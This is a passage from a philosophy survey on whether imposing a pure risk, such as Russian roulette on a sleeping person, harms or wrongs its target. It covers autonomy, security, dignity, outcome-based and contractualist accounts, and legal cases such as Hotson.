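Even if we grant the premise, it isn't obvious how it applies to Roulette, because Target is asleep and isn't choosing anything. One might say that the bullet would have taken away all her future choices. Bowen replies with a longer version of Two Doors, in which door A leads to a second choice, between A1 and A2, and door B to one between B1 and B2. Locker again locks B, and Chooser again goes through A. Her first choice was not autonomous, but her second one is, since A1 and A2 are both open to her. Locker only created a risk that she would never get to make a second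 choice. If that risk were enough to make her second choice non-autonomous, a single choice made from too few options would make every later choice in a person's life non-autonomous. Similarly, Shooter risked taking away Target's future choices, but Target still has all of them in the morning.

A better reply draws on Oberdiek's view that autonomy covers how we choose to be as well as what we choose to do. He borrows the phrase "doings and beings" from the economist Amartya Sen. Target chose to be asleep in her own bed, and Shooter made that unsafe. Bowen allows that Shooter might have stopped Target's choice to go to sleep from being autonomous, but he doubts that any lost option would explain why Shooter's act matters so much.

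Placani has the same doubt about an example from Oberdiek's earlier work, in which someone shoots at you and the bullet just misses your head without your noticing. Oberdiek says that the shot restricted your freedom of safe movement, because one step to the left would have killed you. Placani agrees but finds this an odd thing to object to, because a person who learned that someone had tried to murder her would hardly complain that she had been unable to step safely to the left.

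The autonomy account also has trouble with people who cannot make autonomous choices, such as very young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. It implies that a round of roulette does them no harm. Bowen finds it implausible that risk should harm the rest of us and not them. Placani adds the case of a person in a coma, who loses no freedom of movement when someone fires a gun at her.

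Oberdiek describes a risk as narrowing a person's "open future", and he cites an essay in which Feinberg argues that a child has a right to an open future. So perhaps a risk to a baby harms the autonomous adult whom the baby will become. Bowen considers this argument and objects that killing a baby may deprive it of the chance to lead an autonomous life, but a baby who survives a risk unhurt still has that chance.

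Oberdiek could accept these gaps and say that risk harms some people in some situations. His account works best for an awake adult with a dangerous option nearby, such as the pedestrian who might have stepped off the kerb as the drunk driver went by. It also deals easily with carelessness. Simons compares two men. One lays a trap that has a 10 per cent chance of catching his intended victim. The other carelessly digs a ditch around someone he hasn't noticed, who has an 80 per cent chance of falling in. The ditch is much worse for the victim's options, although the trap sounds more sinister. Presumably a natural sinkhole would be as bad as the ditch. But Oberdiek also wrote that the moral significance of pure risking lies in this loss of autonomy. If firing at a person in a coma matters as much as firing at a pedestrian, that claim is too strong.

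### Depending on luck

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, offers a different candidate, security. His main subject is killing, which he argues is worse the more likely the act was, from the killer's point of view, to kill an innocent person. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building without being certain it is empty and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the probability that someone is inside is 0.01. In the other, it is 0.8 because Allie can hear a voice, though it might be a television. Lazar thinks she wrongs Bruce more gravely in the second version, partly because she does more damage to his security.

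The argument also applies to pure risk. Suppose Allie exposes Charlie to the same danger at the same time, and he miraculously survives. Lazar says she damaged both men's security but violated only Bruce's right to life.

Lazar takes his idea of security from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who pointed out that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances. You and I are not really friends if I would drop you for losing your money, even if you never lose it. Similarly, Lazar thinks a person is secure only if she avoids wrongful harm and would also avoid it in a range of situations in which she was less lucky. Target woke up unhurt only because the cylinder happened to stop in the right place, and so was not secure in this sense.

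Security has obvious practical benefits, such as peace of mind, but a pure risk doesn't affect them. Stephen John's proposal that risk harms people by undermining their ability to make reasonable plans faces the same problem. Jonathan Herington replies that people only have to *believe* they are safe in order to plan, and Target believes it. Lazar therefore needs security to be valuable in itself, and he gives two reasons to think it is. The first is that people who depend on luck have less control over their lives, so they are less autonomous. The second is that a person's security often rests on the goodwill of other people, who are disposed not to hurt her and to help if somebody else does. Lazar thinks we are better off when others care about us in this way, even if we never need their help.

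Bowen thinks that the first reason has the same problems as the autonomy account, since babies have no control over their lives to lose. He also has a doubt about the second reason, because it isn't clear how other people's dispositions affect how well a person's life goes unless she has a valuable relationship with them. That exception may cover Target, who shares a house with Shooter and might reasonably care whether Shooter would mind killing her, but it wouldn't apply if a stranger had fired through the window. But goodwill matters at least as much to babies as to adults, so if Lazar's second reason is sound, it applies to people whom Oberdiek's account leaves out.

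Bowen also suspects that the definition of security is circular. If security means that a person's wellbeing is safely protected, then security can't itself be part of her wellbeing, because the definition would refer to itself. Lazar could probably avoid this by defining security as protection from other harms, such as death and injury.

A harder problem is to explain what Shooter's *act* adds, since dispositions exist before anyone acts on them. If Target is insecure because her housemate would play Russian roulette with her for fun, she was already insecure the evening before Shooter did so. Lazar discusses a similar case, in which Allie acts on a probability of 0.01 but would have gone ahead at anything up to 0.8. He is open to the idea that her dispositions may be more fundamental to Bruce's security than her beliefs, but he ultimately prefers to judge the act by what it committed her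 to, a risk of 0.01. That is a sensible way to judge what Allie did, but a less convincing account of how secure Bruce was, because his safety depended on what she was prepared to do.

Because Lazar focuses on what an act reveals, he uses Allie's own credence, provided that it is sincere and sane. Only her credence shows in what other circumstances she would have gone ahead. He allows that Bruce's probabilities and objective ones may also matter to security. He and Oberdiek would therefore disagree about a driver who honestly but stupidly fails to see a danger. Oberdiek would say that the pedestrian is at high risk, because he relies on a reasonable person's evidence. Lazar would rely on the driver's own credence, which shows only that the driver would take a low risk.

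### Being a target

Placani thinks the near miss matters because somebody tried to kill you. In one of her cases, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but doesn't shoot because a car blocks her view. Placani holds that the mother is worse off than before, although she is unhurt and unaware, because her daughter made her a target.

This sets back an interest in dignity, by which Placani means having other people treat one as a moral equal. Someone who acts in order to hurt another person, without her consent and without justification, denies that she is an equal. Feinberg did not include dignity in his list of welfare interests, but Placani argues that it belongs there because a person needs fair treatment as a moral agent before she can carry out any plan of life. On Placani's view, dignity depends partly on how a person stands in relation to others, so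 they can damage it by the way they treat her, even while she sleeps. Placani therefore has to reject the common idea that every human being has dignity simply by being human and can never lose it, since nobody could damage dignity if that were all there was to it.

Perry's view is closer to this one than it might seem, because his list of core interests, the ones whose setback counts as harm, includes dignity and autonomy. He assumes that a risk sets back none of them, and Placani objects that this assumes his conclusion. Her objection is fair, but she still has to show that a risk does set back dignity. She admits that she has no full theory of dignity and claims only that some risks are harmful.

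Placani limits that claim to risks that one person intentionally imposes on another without consent and with the further aim of doing harm. She contrasts these with the case of Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting. He intends to make the race more dangerous, but he would be devastated if anybody got hurt. It is not clear that Shooter aims to do harm. She seems to want the thrill of the game, and she is content when it ends with a click. If she doesn't want Target dead, she is more like Martin than like the daughter.

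Placani does allow that reckless and negligent risks can also offend against dignity, without saying which ones. Lazar's paper has an argument about respect that could help here, because he thinks that indifference is disrespectful enough and that ill will isn't required. He even suggests a rough way to measure it. Let *B* be the value to Allie of demolishing the building, *V* the value of not killing an innocent person, and *p* the probability that she will kill one. She gets *B* for certain, so by going ahead she treats it as worth at least the expected loss:

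*B* ≥ *p* × *V*

With *p* at 0.8, Allie treats not killing someone as worth at most 1.25 times her commercial gain. With *p* at 0.01, she could be valuing it at up to 100 times the gain, which is much better but still not much for a life. By the same arithmetic, Shooter treats not killing Target as worth at most six times the fun of one round. That is plainly an insult, whatever Shooter hoped would happen. Lazar, however, uses the calculation to show how gravely Allie wrongs Bruce. Anyone who wants to use it to argue that imposing a risk is itself a harm still has to show that such insults leave people worse off.

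Bowen objects that Placani's explanation is circular. We think it disrespectful to play roulette with Target because we already think people have a duty not to put her at risk, so the disrespect can't explain why the risk matters. Placani has a partial answer, because she doesn't start from a duty about risk. She argues first that it is wrong to act for the sake of hurting someone, since that is a bad reason to act, and only then that being wronged in this way can be a harm. This avoids the circularity but concedes half of Bowen's point, because her argument treats the act as wrong before settling whether it is harmful, so the harm is not what makes it wrong.

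Bowen's other objection is about justified risks. An injury that I inflict in justified self-defence is still a harm, but I don't disrespect a culpable attacker by fighting him off. So if my blow misses, Placani's account implies that the risk I imposed on him did not harm him, whereas an equally dangerous blow from him that missed would have harmed me. Bowen finds it strange that whether a risk is harmful should depend on whether it was justified, when an injury is harmful either way.

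The best reply is that a loss of dignity, unlike a broken jaw, can depend on whether the person who caused it was entitled to act that way. Insults work similarly, since whether a remark is an insult can depend on whether the speaker was entitled to make it. But this reply makes the harm depend much more on the attitude behind the act than on the danger. Rowe argues that an act can affront someone's dignity without putting them in any objective danger. If Beth aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, unaware that her only round is a blank, she affronts his dignity just as much as if there had been an objective chance of killing him.

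Placani's account covers the person in a coma, her own example against Oberdiek, and the sleeping Target if indifference counts. To include infants, she would have to base dignity on a person's worth as a human being, as she does when discussing the coma, and not on moral agency, as she does elsewhere. No version of her account covers dangers that nobody imposes. If a rotten tree might have fallen on Target's bed in the night but did not, nobody insulted Target, so Placani would have to say that the tree did her no harm, even if it was as likely to kill her as Shooter was.

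## The view that only outcomes harm

Perry, Rowe and Bowen hold that neither the rotten tree nor Shooter harmed Target, because neither killed her, though either might have. Their view gives the same result for babies, people in comas and people who enjoy danger, since it doesn't depend on what anyone wants or how many options they have.

Outcomes include more than death and broken bones, though. Perry's list of interests also includes privacy, property and freedom from distress. He discusses Feinberg's example of a kidnapper who makes a woman miss a beauty contest, which she would have won along with a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before. Perry replies that the kidnapper harmed her by taking away her opportunity to enter, which set back her autonomy. He thinks a stranger who innocently sent her to the wrong city would have harmed her in the same way.

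So Perry already accepts much of what Oberdiek says about lost options. He doubts that a risk is a harm when it leaves a person's body, nerves, options and dignity exactly as they were. He grants that we each have an interest in other people not endangering us, as well as in their not injuring us. But since he doesn't count every setback to an interest as a harm, he can still deny that a bare risk harms anyone. He needs a reason for drawing the line there, and in a 1995 essay he gives one based on the *Hotson* case.

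### A hundred patients with the same injury

The claimant in *Hotson* was a schoolboy who fell from a tree and injured his hip. The hospital negligently failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he became disabled. Even with prompt treatment, he would have had a 75 per cent risk of the disability, but the delay made it inevitable (McGregor 2009, *McGregor on Damages*). He claimed damages for losing his 25 per cent chance of avoiding it.

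The House of Lords refused because the boy would probably have become disabled anyway. When an English court decides what happened in the past, it asks whether the defendant's act more probably than not caused the loss. The claimant recovers in full if it did and gets nothing otherwise.

Perry's argument, to which Oberdiek responds in his 2012 paper, is about what the boy lost. Suppose 100 patients have the same injury, and with proper care 75 of them would have deteriorated and 25 would not. If we knew enough about the patients, we could tell which were which. Suppose everything depends on how many blood vessels survived the fall. In 25 patients enough survived, so they lost a working hip because of the hospital's negligent delay. In the other 75 too few survived, so the delay made no difference. The hospital therefore caused 25 of the injuries and not the other 75, and there is no further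 loss, such as the loss of a 25 per cent chance of recovery, that all 100 patients share.

Some arithmetic makes the lost chance look more real than this. Suppose the hospital neglects all 100 patients and the disability is worth £100,000. The English rule pays nobody, although the hospital disabled 25 people. If the hospital instead paid each patient for a lost chance, it would pay

100 × 0.25 × £100,000 = £2,500,000,

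which is exactly the value of the 25 hips. That is a good reason to want such a rule, since it makes careless hospitals pay for what they do. But 75 of the payments go to people who lost nothing by the delay, and the other 25 patients get a quarter of what they lost. The total comes out right because it is the price of 25 disabilities. It gives us no reason to think that each patient suffered a separate loss worth £25,000.

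The same question came before the House of Lords in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), where a delay had roughly halved the chance that a patient, Mr Gregg, would avoid a deterioration that later occurred. The trial judge thought *Hotson* required him to dismiss the claim, and Mr Gregg's appeals failed.

Neither case involves a pure risk, because both patients got worse. But Perry's way of sorting people works just as well for Roulette. If 600 people each sleep through one round, about 100 will die and 500 will wake up. Anyone who could see inside the revolvers could say in advance who was in which group. For the 500, every hammer falls on an empty chamber, and it is hard to find anything that they lost. (Bowen has a separate puzzle about how a risk harm would add to the deaths of the other 100.)

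On the account of harm Perry gave in 2003, it isn't clear that the hospital harmed even the 25. He thinks that pure omissions cause nothing, and that a doctor who improves a patient's condition less than she should have has failed to benefit him, not harmed him. He does allow that a failure to act can involve harm when someone relied on the other person to act and was worse off as a result, and the boy may have relied on the hospital in that way. We can avoid the problem by imagining instead a hospital that gives all 100 patients a drug that destroys the joint.

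### The right group for Felix

Perry's method of sorting also deals with the reference class problem. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) gives the example of Felix, a married 60-year-old man who eats meat, exercises regularly and smokes. Heart attacks are much more common among 60-year-old men who smoke and eat meat than among people who exercise regularly, and Felix belongs to both groups.

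In a 2007 essay that Adler quotes, Perry says that the only group with any claim to be the right one is the group of people who match Felix on every fact that affects whether he will have a heart attack, such as the state of each artery and what he will eat next Tuesday. In a deterministic universe, either everyone in that group has a heart attack or no one does, so the rate is 100 per cent or zero. If it is 100 per cent, Felix has a heart attack, which is an ordinary outcome harm. If it is zero, he doesn't, and belonging to that group can hardly be bad for him.

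If Finkelstein uses a broader group, she needs to explain why that group determines what happened to this particular passenger. If she uses the narrowest one, the risk is no longer distinct from the outcome.

Oberdiek replies that Perry's argument applies only to material harm, the kind for which a court might order compensation. The fact that 75 patients lost no hip doesn't show that they lost nothing else, and Oberdiek thinks that a risk takes away safe options, which is a nonmaterial loss. He has a point about the limits of the hospital example, but we can sort options much as we sort patients. The hidden trap really would have caught the woman if she had taken the path, so that option was unsafe however much we know about it. If someone instead fires one round of Russian roulette at the path and the chamber is empty, then with enough knowledge we can say that walking there would have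 been perfectly safe.

Oberdiek can avoid that result by judging safety by the evidence a reasonable person would have, but then he has to explain how a fact about evidence can deprive the walker of anything.

The dispute about harm also doesn't settle who should pay. If Handfield and Pisciotta are right that Perry's objections do not defeat McCarthy's theory of liability for risk, a legislature could agree with Perry about the 75 patients and still make the hospital pay all 100.

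### How could a belief harm anyone?

On Feinberg's account, a risk harms Adam only if it sets back one of his interests. Rowe can't see how any risk, considered by itself, could interfere with an interest enough to do that. He calls this the interference objection and applies it to each kind of probability in turn.

Rowe uses the case of Beth's blank to address probabilities that depend on belief or evidence. If the blank had gone off, the smoke would have helped to convince Beth that she had shot Adam, but he would have been unharmed. The one-in-six risk existed only in Beth's mind, and Rowe says a degree of belief "cannot plausibly set back anything". He thinks the same is true of a reasonable person's belief, since a reasonable person would have made the same mistake.

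One could reply that Adam's bench becomes unsafe for him once he notices the gun, but then he is frightened, and the risk is no longer pure.

In a 2024 reply to Rowe, Stefánsson mostly accepts this argument but notes an exception. Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth's loving him, even though her love would exist only in her mind. If so, the fact that something exists only in Beth's mind doesn't prove that it can't affect Adam's interests.

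The exception seems right, but it doesn't help a theory of risk harm much. Adam might care about Beth's love because it is an attitude towards him, but her belief that he has a one-in-six chance of dying is hardly an attitude towards anyone. A passer-by who saw Beth load the gun could share that belief and be horrified by it, and nobody would say that the passer-by was harming Adam. If anything in Beth's mind harms him, it is her willingness to act on the belief.

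### Deadly Bingo and the guardian

Objective risks may have a better claim to being harms. In Rowe's next case, Deadly Bingo, Beth points a loaded gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with twenty balls. If ball 13 comes up, the gun fires. Adam again knows nothing about it, but this time the danger doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

Suppose another ball comes up. If the risk harmed Adam, when did it start to do so? Rowe considers three answers:

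- It harmed him when Beth set up the contraption. But the machine was not yet running, so there was no risk.
- It harmed him when the machine drew the ball. But by then the matter was settled, and nothing about the draw was uncertain any more.
- It harmed him from the moment Beth pressed the start button and the balls began to tumble.

The third answer is the natural one, and I don't think the question of timing alone weakens it much. Epicurus raised a similar puzzle about when death harms the person who dies, and most people don't conclude that death is harmless. Adler answers such puzzles by saying that if one life is worse for a person than another, this is true of her throughout that life. A defender of risk harm could say the same about a life that contains a round of Deadly Bingo.

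But Rowe has a better argument against the third answer. In it, a perfect predictor knows every cause at work in the machine and can tell as soon as it starts that ball 13 will not come up. She tells this to a guardian who looks after Adam's interests. Rowe thinks a rational guardian would then pay nothing to have the risk removed, just as she would pay nothing to stop someone from pulling the trigger of a gun that was certainly empty. If the risk were itself a harm, she would have a reason to pay to remove it.

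If Adam's death is scored at 600, as in Roulette, the guardian faces an expected harm of 600 × 1/20 = 30 before she hears the prediction. She might sensibly let Adam suffer an injury scored at 20 to stop the machine. After she hears the prediction, she wouldn't let him suffer even a scratch to stop it. The prediction changed her information without affecting the machine or Adam. This suggests that she was willing to accept the injury because he might die, not because anything bad was already happening to him.

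A defender could object that Rowe is assuming his conclusion. Locke's man happily stays in a locked room, but a guardian who valued his freedom might pay to unlock the door even if she knew he was going to stay. The defender could say that Adam's guardian might value his safety in the same way. But the cases differ, because the door would have stopped the man if he had tried to leave. Given how the balls were moving, the machine was not going to hurt Adam whether he sat still or moved around, so it is hard to say what switching it off would add to his safety.

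Someone might also say that the risk harms Adam because real people can't predict perfectly. Rowe replies that the harm would then depend on our ignorance, so the probability would again be one that exists in people's minds.

### Stefánsson's ideal reasoner

Stefánsson thinks that Rowe's objections succeed in a deterministic world if risks are beliefs or frequencies, but fail if risks are the degrees of belief of Bradley's ideal reasoner, who knows everything that can be known. He answers the interference objection by saying that such a probability depends only on the facts, as a temperature does. On timing, he says that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that pressing it makes it objectively possible that ball 13 will come up.

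He has a cleverer answer to Rowe's case of the perfect predictor. If somebody can predict with certainty that ball 13 will not come up, the ideal reasoner will be certain too. The objective probability of Adam's death is then zero, so Adam is not at risk and his guardian is right to pay nothing. Because the case involves no risk, it can't show that risks are harmless. If the predictor is less than perfect, Adam may be at risk, but Rowe gives no reason to think that the guardian would then refuse to pay.

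This answers the argument as Rowe states it, but it doesn't show that risks harm people. A guardian who isn't sure what will happen will pay to stop the machine, but she would do so even if she agreed with Perry, because she would want to prevent Adam's death.

Stefánsson's positive case depends on his examples. A temperature that makes it unsafe for a woman to go for a run does seem to damage her interests if she wants to run. If she was going to stay indoors anyway, she has lost at most an option, and the case then relies on Oberdiek's account, with its difficulties. Stefánsson's other example is a woman with an undetected heart condition. She seems worse off than other people partly because her heart is diseased, which is a defect in her health however likely it is to kill her. A fairer test is a healthy woman who unknowingly sits under an icicle that has the same probability of killing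 her. If the icicle doesn't fall, it is much less obvious that anything bad has happened to her.

### If the draw is really a matter of chance

Whether the perfect predictor is possible depends on what the world is like. Suppose Beth replaces the balls with a radioactive atom, and the gun fires if the atom decays within a minute. On a common understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom or its surroundings settles beforehand whether it will decay in that minute, so even a predictor who knew every cause could give only a probability. Oberdiek says in a note that full knowledge would not help with such processes because there is "no foreordained fact of the matter" to know.

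If chances are irreducible in this way, Rowe's predictor can't exist. Perry's sorting also fails, since two people could share every causally relevant fact and one could die while the other lived. Perry seems aware of this, because he limits his claim about rates of 100 per cent and zero to a deterministic universe. Stefánsson also says that Rowe's argument may not make much sense for an indeterministic process.

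This is the best case for risk harm, because the danger to Adam is now a fact about the world that no amount of information would remove. But the danger could be real without being bad for him. Adler briefly considers irreducible chances and finds it hard to see why being subject to one would reduce the good things in a person's life. We can also test the idea without a predictor by asking the guardian the next morning, after the minute has passed without the atom decaying, whether she wants something for Adam in return. If Beth had broken his leg, she would, even after it healed. Finkelstein would say that she would also want something for the minute in front of the gun, and Perry would say that she wouldn't. Irreducible chance removes one argument for the outcome view, but the guardian still can't point to any way in which Adam is worse off.

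In a deterministic world, Stefánsson has a different problem. If the ideal reasoner can know the exact position and speed of every ball, she can work out the draw, so the probability of ball 13 is either zero or one. Likewise, if any threatened harm did not occur, its probability was zero all along, so there was no risk of it. Pure objective risks would then harm people if they existed, but none would exist. Even the woman with the heart condition would not have been at risk, because the reasoner would know that she was never going to be under enough stress to kill her.

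Stefánsson says that his conclusion holds whether or not the world is deterministic. To get a pure risk in a deterministic world, he has to limit what it is possible to know, perhaps by supposing that no instrument could ever measure the balls precisely enough. If the laws of nature impose that limit, the resulting probability could still be as objective as a temperature. But if the limit comes from the instruments we happen to have, someone could remove the risk to Adam without going near the machine, by inventing a better camera or an AI system that predicted the balls more accurately. The supposed harm would then look a lot like the ignorance that Rowe complained about.

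A third possibility, which Rowe himself assumes, is that objective chances between zero and one are compatible with determinism. On one such theory, chances depend on large patterns in what actually happens. Lottery machines draw each of their twenty balls about equally often, so the chance of ball 13 is one in twenty, even though the exact starting positions determine each draw. Stefánsson suggests in a note that these "Humean chances" would answer Rowe just as well as Bradley's probabilities do. I doubt it. Stefánsson's answer to the predictor was that the probability falls to zero if anyone can be certain of the result. On the Humean theory, the chance can stay at one in twenty while the predictor is certain. The guardian then knows both that Adam faces an objective chance of death and that he will survive. If she still pays nothing, as seems sensible, Rowe's argument succeeds.

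Rowe concedes that someone might yet find an interest that an objective risk can set back. He adds that people would have trouble using such an account to guide their actions, because they usually can't find out what the objective risks are. Beth, for instance, has no way of knowing that her revolver holds a blank.

### Adler on the risk of death

Adler reaches a similar conclusion about frequencies by examining the main theories of wellbeing. In 2003 he had already argued that death makes the person who dies worse off, and that risk can make people worse off when it means someone's degree of belief but not when it means a frequency. He returns to the question in his book, in a section on whether the risk of death is itself a welfare setback.

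He first distinguishes two ways a risk might matter. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies that are alike except that one leaves somebody with a higher risk of an early death. It should normally choose the other policy, because that gives the person better prospects. This reason is enough to justify a great deal of safety regulation, and people who think that only outcomes harm can accept all of it. It is a further question whether risk itself also affects how well a life goes, once we know everything that happened in it.

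Everyone dies eventually, so Adler asks about the risk of *premature* death. An event imposes such a risk on a person if there is some probability that it will cause her death, and the size of the risk is that probability. He then takes the theories in turn, beginning with frequencies:

- If wellbeing consists of experiences, a frequency can't affect it. A woman's fear of a risk is part of her experience, but the frequency isn't.
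- If wellbeing consists of objective goods such as knowledge and friendship, Perry's argument about reference classes applies. Any broad group is an arbitrary choice, and in a deterministic world the narrowest one adds nothing to death itself.
- If wellbeing consists of getting what one prefers, a frequency could make someone worse off, but only if she cared about it for its own sake. Adler imagines two versions of a woman's life with the same birth date, the same death date and the same events, except that her frequency-based risk of death is higher in one of them. He thinks it would be quite idiosyncratic to mind the difference.

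The third case allows for people like Bloggs. Adler says that an analyst comparing policies can safely ignore them, though he does not say they are irrational. Ignoring them is a reasonable way to simplify a calculation, but the claim that an analyst can do so is weaker than Bowen's view that risk never harms anyone.

Adler thinks that beliefs about risk can make a life go worse in two ways. The first is fear, which he thinks is worse when it comes with a belief that one might die than when it is only an unpleasant feeling. This can't apply to a pure risk, because the victim has no such belief. The second is an insult to the victim's dignity. In his example, which closely resembles Roulette, someone who feels contempt for another person plays Russian roulette behind that person's back. Adler finds it plausible that this makes the victim's life go worse, even though she never learns of it.

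Rowe is close to Placani on this point, and so does not hold that only injuries and distress harm people. But the probability in his example is the gunman's belief, so the insult would have been the same if a contemptuous gunman had loaded a blank by mistake. Rowe doesn't rule out that wrongful behaviour of this kind can harm someone, only that this would be a harm of *risk*.

Adler's argument is about frequencies and beliefs, and he leaves open whether other kinds of objective chance could make a person worse off. He suspects that the best account of such chances may be fairly close to the frequency account, in which case his argument may apply to them too. But the chance that a single radioactive atom will decay seems to belong to that atom and not to any group, so the outcome view still needs an argument that chances of this kind don't make people worse off.

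## Wronging someone by risk without harming them

Beth should not have wired the radioactive atom to a gun and pointed the gun at Adam, even if the atom did him no harm. Philosophers who take the third position on pure risk agree with Perry that only outcomes harm people, so they accept that Shooter left Target no worse off. But they also think that Shooter breached a duty to her. That breach distinguishes Shooter from the rotten tree, which cannot have duties.

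It is hard to say what Target's right protected, since nothing happened to her. On the interest theory, a right necessarily protects its holder's wellbeing, but Target's wellbeing was unaffected. In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen (2022) answers that whether a right protects someone's wellbeing depends on both what did happen and what would have happened in circumstances that could just as easily have come about. He calls this the Safety Condition. In Target's case, the cylinder could just as easily have stopped with the bullet under the hammer. This resembles Lazar's idea of security, but Lazar thinks an insecure person's life goes worse. Bowen uses these alternative circumstances only to determine what a right covers, so he doesn't have to show that Target's life went worse.

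### Why risk harm explains so little of the wrong

None of this would be necessary if risk harm could explain why Shooter acted wrongly. Maheshwari (2021) considers two versions of that explanation. On the Constitutive Claim, being at risk is itself a way of being worse off. On the Contingent Claim, a risk harms people through its effects, such as fear or expensive precautions.

She rejects the Constitutive Claim, partly because it gives the wrong degrees of harm. Suppose a risk harms an airline passenger by frustrating her wish not to be injured. On standard preference theories, the harm is the intensity of the wish multiplied by the number of hours it goes unsatisfied. If the intensity is 10 and the flight lasts an hour, the harm is 10 whether the chance of injury is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

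Oberdiek's account has a similar problem, because he says what matters about a risk is that it makes harm possible. A trap outside your door might work one time in two, one in 20 or one in 200. Harm is possible in each case, so each trap seems to take away the same option. Oberdiek could reply that the third trap is safe enough to leave the option acceptable, but he would still have to explain why the first is worse than the second.

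Maheshwari accepts the Contingent Claim for a narrow range of cases. A pedestrian who sees a reckless driver coming and jumps aside has suffered a fright, and the driver wronged her by causing it. But the driver also seems to wrong a blindfolded pedestrian, who feels nothing. And if a pedestrian thinks the chance of a crash is one in two when it is one in a thousand, much of her terror may come from her mistake rather than the risk. The Contingent Claim can't explain any pure risk in Rowe's strict sense.

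### What a driver owes a pedestrian

Rahul Kumar's explanation is contractualist. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, even if the victim ends up no worse off. Kumar thinks that a reckless driver risks a pedestrian's life without a justification he could offer her. *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari 2024) describes an earlier version of Kumar's view, on which someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper frustrates her legitimate expectations about how others should behave. An expectation here is a demand that a person is entitled to make, not a prediction, so the sleeper can have one while she is asleep, whether or not she enjoys danger or has ever thought about guns.

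Contractualists disagree about whose complaints should count. Suppose a delivery service exposes each of a million people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death and saves all of them a little time. Ex ante, each person has a tiny complaint, which the time saved may well outweigh. But there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will die, and ex post, that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about slow deliveries. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to prohibit many useful activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends ex post contractualism as a viable view and looks for the best response to this problem.

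Shooter has no defence on either version of contractualism. Ex ante, she gave Target a one-in-six chance of death for her own amusement. Ex post, nobody died in this round, but contractualists assess general principles, and some housemates would die under a principle that let people play Russian roulette on them.

### The driver who does not know

Oberdiek objects that such accounts explain why we blame the risk-taker, not why the act was impermissible. A driver's indifference to a pedestrian's life is a fault in his attitude, and whether he may drive is a separate question. Biopolitical Philosophy's *The Morality of Risk and Harm* (2020) traces the confusion to the word "wrong", which we use both when we decide what to do and when we decide whom to blame.

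We can test the objection on a driver who wishes nobody harm and doesn't know that he is dangerous. His brake warning light has been on for a week, but he assumes the light is faulty. Kumar can condemn the driving itself, because pedestrians can legitimately expect drivers to check their brakes when a warning light comes on, and this driver couldn't justify to them his failure to do so. Oberdiek would be right if Kumar's complaint were only about contempt, since it then wouldn't apply to this driver. Handfield and Pisciotta treat liability similarly. They use the probability that the driver could reasonably be expected to work out, so his own wildly optimistic estimate doesn't excuse him.

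Suppose a good mechanic passed the brakes that morning but missed a hidden crack. The driver could justify his driving to any pedestrian, so on Kumar's account he wrongs nobody. Yet if the mechanic discovered the crack an hour later, he would ring the driver and tell him that he mustn't drive the car. So driving the car is impermissible here, even though the driver is not to blame for doing it.

Oberdiek can hardly use this case against Kumar, though, because Oberdiek judges risks by a reasonable person's evidence, and a reasonable person would believe that this car was safe. To condemn the second driver, we have to judge him by the actual state of his brakes. But then we should also judge Shooter by the actual state of her revolver, which had an empty chamber under the hammer.

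### A right that almost everyone infringes

A simpler explanation is that Target has a right that other people not put her at risk. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, calls this the Risk Thesis. The obvious objection is that such a right forbids too much. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and a man who lights his gas stove puts his neighbours at risk. If they are all infringing rights, it seems that nobody may do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

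McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I will die without a little of a drug that you have plenty of. I may take it, even though it is yours and I will owe you compensation. Following Thomson, he holds that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm.

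A small risk needs only a small benefit to justify it, and an ordinary drive usually provides one. The benefit of speeding normally doesn't justify the risk, but it might if the driver is carrying a badly injured passenger.

One pair of cases seems hard to explain this way. A man's Sunday drive puts someone who lives by the road at a one-in-a-million risk of death. He would get equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on her with a gun that had a million chambers. Her risk and his pleasure are the same in both cases, but many people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suggests that intentions may matter too. That seems right if the roulette player wants the risk for its own sake, while the driver would be just as happy if there were no risk.

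A more cautious theory would give people a right only against *high* risks. McCarthy objects with the case of a man getting rid of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will bear a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a one-in-a-million risk. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes a right and pouring it into the river doesn't, although the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river.

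McCarthy therefore accepts that there are trivial infringements of rights, such as driving past someone and giving her a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Thomson counted this against the thesis, and it does sound odd that we infringe one another's rights all day without asking or apologising. McCarthy says we ought to ask first, other things being equal, but not when asking would be unduly onerous, as it would be for a driver who had to consult every pedestrian. He suspects that the idea still sounds odd because we think of rights as absolute.

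The thesis can also justify the housemate's breaking Shooter's wrist while the chamber is empty. McCarthy compares defensive force with the size of the risk, not with the injury that would have followed. The expected harm in Roulette was 100, easily enough to justify a broken wrist. But this justification depends on his assumption that expected consequences, not actual ones, determine what is permissible. He concedes that much can be said for the other view and defends his own elsewhere.

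### Being in someone else's power

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that imposing a risk can be wrong because it exercises a dominating power over someone. The idea comes from republican political theory, which Pettit helped to develop. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Laborde, in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes the theory as holding that people are unfree if they are subject to a *risk* of arbitrary interference.

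One of Maheshwari and Nyholm's opening cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a resident's ten-year-old son. If the company decided how much risk the residents would face without giving them a say, the residents can complain of domination even if no car ever hits anyone.

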